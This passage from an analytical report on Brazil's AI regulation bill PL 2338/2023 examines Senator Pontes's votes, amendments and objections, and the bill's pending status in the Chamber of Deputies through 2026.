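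It makes sense for the Chamber to seek an agreement with the Senate first, because the Senate has the last word on the Chamber's amendments and could undo changes made without consulting senators. But this condition also gives the senators who struck the December bargains a say before the Chamber votes. That could make the bargains harder to change and the rules on platforms or information integrity harder to restore. The Chamber had not yet settled whether to restore those rules, as Ribeiro had not finished his report.

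Viana had wanted the bill to include incentives for data centres and regretted that the Senate had rejected his amendment. In mid-June 2026 Ribeiro ruled out adding such incentives in the Chamber and asked Congress to give priority to a separate bill on the subject (Sobreira, 2026, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*). This kept the argument about investment out of the AI bill, which was already contentious.

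On 25 August, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still described Ribeiro as the rapporteur and said he was keeping the bill in view despite the intensity of the 2026 election campaign. This suggests continued interest, but not that a vote was close.

*Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* (Vilanova, 2026), published in December 2026, reports that the Chamber had passed a separate competition bill, which could easily be confused with PL 2338/2023. That bill allows regulation of "big techs" and aims to stop large platforms from favouring their own products. It was on its way to the Senate, whereas PL 2338/2023 had come from there. It does not put recommendation algorithms back on the AI bill's high-risk list.

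News coverage shows no Chamber vote on PL 2338/2023 by early December 2026. This is weak evidence, but the bill was probably still pending there almost two years after the Senate approved it. If so, neither side has yet gained anything in law from the agreements of December 2024, because the duties that platforms escaped were never in force and artists are still waiting for the payments provided for in the copyright chapter.

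## What Pontes voted for and what he objected to

If the Chamber amends the bill, senators will have to vote on it again, so it matters how firmly each supported the 2024 text. Pontes's support is hard to judge because he missed the committee's vote, did not dissent when the bill passed on the floor, and then used his speaking time to list its faults.

### His attendance and votes

The committee's minutes for 5 December, Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), list three absent members, Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, Vanderlan Cardoso and Pontes. They add a detail only for Pontes, citing request 728/2024-CDir, which he presumably addressed to the Senate's governing board. They do not give the reason for the request.

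Other requests in the same numbered series give some idea of what it was. In one, dated 3 December, Eliziane Gama asked the board to count a day's absence as a political mission (Senado Federal, 2024). Pontes himself had asked in September for leave to attend a congress of space explorers in the Netherlands (Senado Federal, *REQ 597/2024*, 2024). He probably asked the board to excuse his absence on 5 December too. The reason for that absence is unknown, and nothing suggests it was a protest.

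On 10 December, Pontes spoke only after the Senate had approved the bill, and said he was happy that the framework had passed. He could still have had his opposition recorded, as Magno Malta did after the result, but the Senate's official log does not list him among the opponents.

That is good evidence that he accepted the bill, but the vote was symbolic, so it is not a recorded "yes". According to the transcript, Pontes was in the chamber when Pacheco called his name, some time after the vote. He was very likely there during the vote too, but the record does not confirm it. His silence also does not show which parts of the text he would have supported if senators had voted on them separately.

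### "No hurry"

Five months before the Senate vote, Pontes was in no rush to pass any law. In an interview published by Congresso em Foco on 22 July 2024, he argued that going first brings a country no advantage. He compared lawmaking to driving at night, in fog, on the winding BR-101 motorway, where a sensible driver stays 50 to 100 metres behind a lorry whose driver knows the road, watches its lights, and stops if it stops. He said Brazil should likewise see how other countries' laws turn out before choosing its own. He also thought it would be more logical for the United Nations to set general guidelines that each country could adapt.

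Pontes saw little danger in waiting, because large companies already have compliance procedures. This reasoning does not extend to smaller firms. The start-ups he later defended on the floor are the least likely to have a compliance department, and small companies can also cause some harms, such as those from a biased hiring tool.

In an opinion article for the same site, Pontes wrote that not using AI is riskier than using it, and he repeated this in the interview. He said the European Union and the United Kingdom had made rules and then had to revise them. He signed the article as vice-president of a parliamentary group for Brazilian competitiveness. The group had taken members to the United States and held a dinner where Gomes, government officials and business representatives discussed the bill. Pontes had a strong interest in competitiveness, but he also wrote that the law must protect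 people.

### His part in the delays

Pontes contributed to the slower timetable but did not cause most of the delay. His clearest contribution was a request for more public hearings, *Requerimento da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil n° 2* (Senado Federal, 2024). The committee approved the request on 18 June, which led to the hearings of July and September.

Pontes chaired the 1 July hearing on how to classify risks, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *17ª* (2024). Most of the seven speakers came from business, including the software association ABES, the industry confederation CNI and a start-up. The next day's panel was more mixed, with a trade-union lawyer, academics and digital-rights groups. Pontes also chaired the September hearing on self-regulation, according to Senado Federal's *22ª* (2024).

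The July hearings delayed the vote by only about two weeks. On 4 July, Viana told the committee that he had agreed with Pontes and other senators to vote the following Tuesday, according to Senado Federal. That Tuesday, Marcos Rogério raised a point of order about how much time members had been given to study the report, according to the Senado Federal transcript. Viana himself wanted to leave the bill until after the October municipal elections, as Congresso em Foco reported in *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial*.

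It is harder to say who was responsible for the long pause from September to late November. Pontes was acting chair for part of the second half of the year and could presumably have called meetings. But Gomes was still negotiating the text, and a meeting without one would have achieved little. Pontes had called the wait healthy in July, so he had no reason to shorten it.

### Fifteen amendments

Pontes filed the first amendment to the bill, a complete alternative text, in November 2023. He filed twelve more on 18 June 2024 and two on 3 July. The descriptions below come from the log and from Gomes's account of 5 December. The article numbers come from the mid-2024 drafts, so they do not always match the approved text.

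| Amendment | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replace the whole bill | Partly accepted |
| 59 | Change art. 6, on the rights of people affected by high-risk systems | Partly accepted |
| 62 | Reword art. 1, on the law's scope and exemptions | Partly accepted |
| 63, 65 | Delete paragraphs of arts. 26 and 27, on impact assessments | Partly accepted |
| 66 | Delete art. 28, also on impact assessments | Partly accepted |
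| 67 | Delete one definition from art. 4 | Accepted |
| 60, 61, 64, 70, 71, 72, 128, 129 | Change or delete parts of arts. 4 to 8, 11, 19, 34 and 59 to 64 | Rejected |

Gomes also credited Pontes with amendments 76 and 97 when he read out his report, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *24ª* (2024). This was a mistake, since the log lists 76 under Marcos Rogério and 97 under Laércio Oliveira. Esperidião Amin, not Pontes, wrote the 14 floor amendments that Amin withdrew (202 to 215) and the 16-article alternative (235).

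It is difficult to say exactly which words in the approved text came from Pontes. Gomes grouped amendments 59 and 62 with four by Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira, and said the six had led him to change the articles on rights and scope. He grouped 63, 65 and 66 with seven others that had led him to remove "excessive" requirements for impact assessments. Gomes kept the assessment itself for high-risk systems, so Pontes got lighter rules but not the full deletions he had asked for. Pontes did get the deletion he requested in amendment 67, but Marcos Rogério had asked for the same one. The deleted text was presumably not the definition of information integrity, which stayed in the bill.

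Gomes first listed these five partial acceptances on 3 December, but he explained two days later that he had already taken up the amendments and had failed to mention them, so the date of the list does little to show when he adopted them. In the July interview, Pontes gave the rapporteur's text 60 points on a scale where Pacheco's original bill was 0 and an ideal text was 100. According to Congresso em Foco, many of Pontes's amendments aimed to loosen restrictions on research and development. The November text moved in that direction by widening the exemption for research and testing, so he would probably have scored it higher, although he never gave a second score.

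### Rules that go out of date

According to the Senado Federal floor transcript, Pontes began his speech of 10 December with what he called the good news, that the hearings had improved the original text. He said he had chaired most of the hearings and had worked on AI since the 1990s. He then turned to the "bad news", a list of points he wanted Congress to address as the bill advanced.

Pontes started from the idea that the bill regulates the use of AI and not AI itself. In his opinion article, he had stated the general rule that lawmakers can regulate only the applications of a technology. The bill's high-risk list mostly follows this rule. Gomes also followed it when he rejected three amendments that would have treated a change in a system's purpose as unimportant, because a new purpose alone can change the level of risk. The duties for general-purpose systems with systemic risk, which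 Pontes did not mention, fit the rule less well because they apply before anyone knows every use of the system.

Pontes then argued that uses of AI change as quickly as the technology, so a law with fixed parameters could soon be obsolete. The committee had addressed this with the SIA's periodic studies under art. 78 and an open high-risk list. Gomes argued that a closed list would make the whole model static.

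Art. 78 is the weaker answer because the SIA can only give an opinion and Congress must still pass the change, a step Pontes said was too slow to repeat constantly. The executive may also never set up the SIA. The open list works faster, but Gomes described it as a way to identify new risks. A senator worried about outdated restrictions would also want a quick way to remove uses from the list.

### Probability, impact and the high-risk list

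Pontes's most technical objection was about how the bill measures risk. He said a proper analysis always combines the probability of harm with its impact, and that the criteria must be objective to avoid legal disputes.

In July he had complained more concretely that the original bill classed everything in health care as high-risk, even software that analyzes mammograms to help a doctor decide. He called this ridiculous and predicted that nobody would develop AI for health care in Brazil any more. The prediction is too strong, because high-risk systems remain legal. But the example is fair, because a doctor who checks the result makes serious harm less likely, and a category that covers the whole sector doesn't account for this.

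His method could differ from the list. Suppose, for example, that an assessor scores probability and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them.

| Use | Probability | Impact | Score | Position under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that decides who gets into an evening course with almost enough places for everyone | 2 | 2 | 4 | High-risk, because student admissions are on the list |
| Translation app that farm workers use to read safety instructions for pesticides | 2 | 5 | 10 | Not on the list |

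The positions in the last column fit the examples in Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024), which lists entrance exams as high-risk and translators as tools that could count as low-risk. The scores instead rank the translation app as riskier than the admissions software, because a worker who misreads a dose may be poisoned, while a rejected applicant can try again next term. If the assessor set the threshold for high risk at 8, the app would need an impact assessment and the admissions software would not.

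But the score depends on who chooses the numbers. If the app's developer claimed a probability of 1 and an impact of 3, the score would fall to 3, below that of the admissions software. Multiplication also gives the same score to a trivial harm that is very frequent (5 × 1) and a deadly one that is very rare (1 × 5). A list avoids both problems, and a company can read it to see roughly how its system would be classified. If the aim is to avoid legal disputes, as Pontes said, a list may well work better than a score.

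The bill also uses both methods. When regulators add a use to the list, they must weigh probability and severity, and Art. 16 requires them to justify the decision. They could add the pesticide app, for example, because of the danger to physical health. This meets Pontes's demand for careful criteria, but only for additions, because senators had already judged the uses on the list. The college in the example could not avoid the heavier duties by showing a low risk score, but it could by leaving the decision to a person, since the entry covers only software that serves as a deciding factor.

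Pontes could have tried to change this himself, but none of his 14 amendments to the rapporteur's drafts refers to art. 14, which contains the high-risk list in the approved text. His alternative text of 2023 may have dealt with the subject. An amendment to art. 14 published by Senado Federal contains almost the same argument, for a law that focuses on applications and takes the probability and severity of harm into account.

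### Start-ups and multinationals

Pontes said that wrongly labeling a use of AI as high-risk would mainly hurt small companies. If Brazil restricts a use, he argued, a multinational can work in another country, and Brazil then loses jobs, revenue and competitiveness. He had told Congresso em Foco that he expected the United States to pass a market-friendly law and invite companies from stricter countries to move there.

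The first part is plausible. An impact assessment costs a ten-person firm a much larger share of its budget than it costs Google, even if the small firm's assessment is simpler. The second part is more doubtful, because a company that leaves Brazil loses its customers there, and Pontes gave no figures for how many companies would leave. The two parts also conflict slightly, because if multinationals left, Brazilian start-ups would lose suppliers and investors but also some of their toughest competitors.

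The text gives small companies some relief through lighter assessments, the research exemption and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The duty to justify additions to the high-risk list also makes it less likely that a company's product will be added unexpectedly. But none of this helps a start-up whose product is already on the list and does little harm, which is the case Pontes had in mind.

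### Anatel, Anvisa and the SIA

Pontes thought lawmakers were tempted to cover every sector in one law because AI affects them all. He feared conflicts with regulators such as Anatel (telecommunications) and Anvisa (health products). He wanted a council with representatives of the different fields and warned that a central agency could duplicate existing powers.

The bill addresses this objection better than any of his others. On 5 December, Gomes had reworded art. 47 to state expressly the powers of the sectoral authorities and the residual role of the coordinating authority. Anvisa would therefore supervise a diagnostic tool, and Anatel would supervise an AI system that manages a telephone network. Gomes made the change in response to amendments by Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus, and said it filled a gap without creating any overlap.

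Two sectoral regulators could still both have a claim over the same case, such as a medical service that a telephone company sells. The coordinating authority could also overlap with them, because it is the data protection authority and has its own powers over any system that uses personal data. A council would help with such cases, and Congresso em Foco reported that the mid-2024 version of the bill already included one for cooperation between regulators. That council might not have had the broad membership Pontes wanted. Gomes rejected an amendment to give business confederations seats in the SIA, because he saw the SIA as a way to coordinate public bodies, not to represent interests.

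### Copyright, users and human decisions

Pontes was more cautious than Girão on copyright. He accepted that authors need protection, but feared that strict rules would push companies to train their systems abroad on foreign data, leaving Brazil with fewer AI companies and with systems less suited to the country. He suggested letting each author state whether developers may train on a work for free or must pay for it. He expected the free works to spread much more widely.

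This resembles the approved text in that both would let authors demand payment. Pontes did not say whether developers should pay for the millions of works whose authors state nothing. If developers could use those works for free, most authors would probably earn nothing. If they had to pay, they would face much the same costs as under the bill.

He also warned that AI learns from its users' answers, so people who use it unethically can make it discriminate. This is a problem for systems that keep learning after release, but many systems do not learn from each conversation. Bias often comes from the original training data, which is the developer's responsibility. The bill's duties to prevent discriminatory bias in high-risk systems address bias from training data better than his remark did.

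Finally, he said that AI must remain an assistant and not replace people in making decisions. He said people therefore need training in how to use it, which lawmakers could not write into the text. In response to an amendment by Fabiano Contarato, Gomes had already included something similar in the bill's guidelines on work, which encourage continuous training programmes for workers. The guidelines create no right to training, so Pontes was correct in the sense that the law alone would not teach anyone to use AI well.

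### Platforms and information integrity

Pontes said nothing in his speech about internet platforms or information integrity. He did not praise the deletions Marcos Rogério had negotiated or ask the Chamber to reverse them. None of his amendments, as described in the log, mentions either subject.

Pontes disliked broad categories and thought that wrong labels harmed innovation, so his general views would fit the removal of platforms from the high-risk list. But the same views could support a narrower entry for recommendation systems whose potential harm is both likely and severe. He also complained mainly on behalf of small companies, while the platform entry would have mattered most to very large ones.

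The available record contains no statement from 2025 or 2026 by Pontes on the bill, so his December 2024 speech is the best guide to his position. In it, he called the approved text "initial" and expected Congress to keep working on it.
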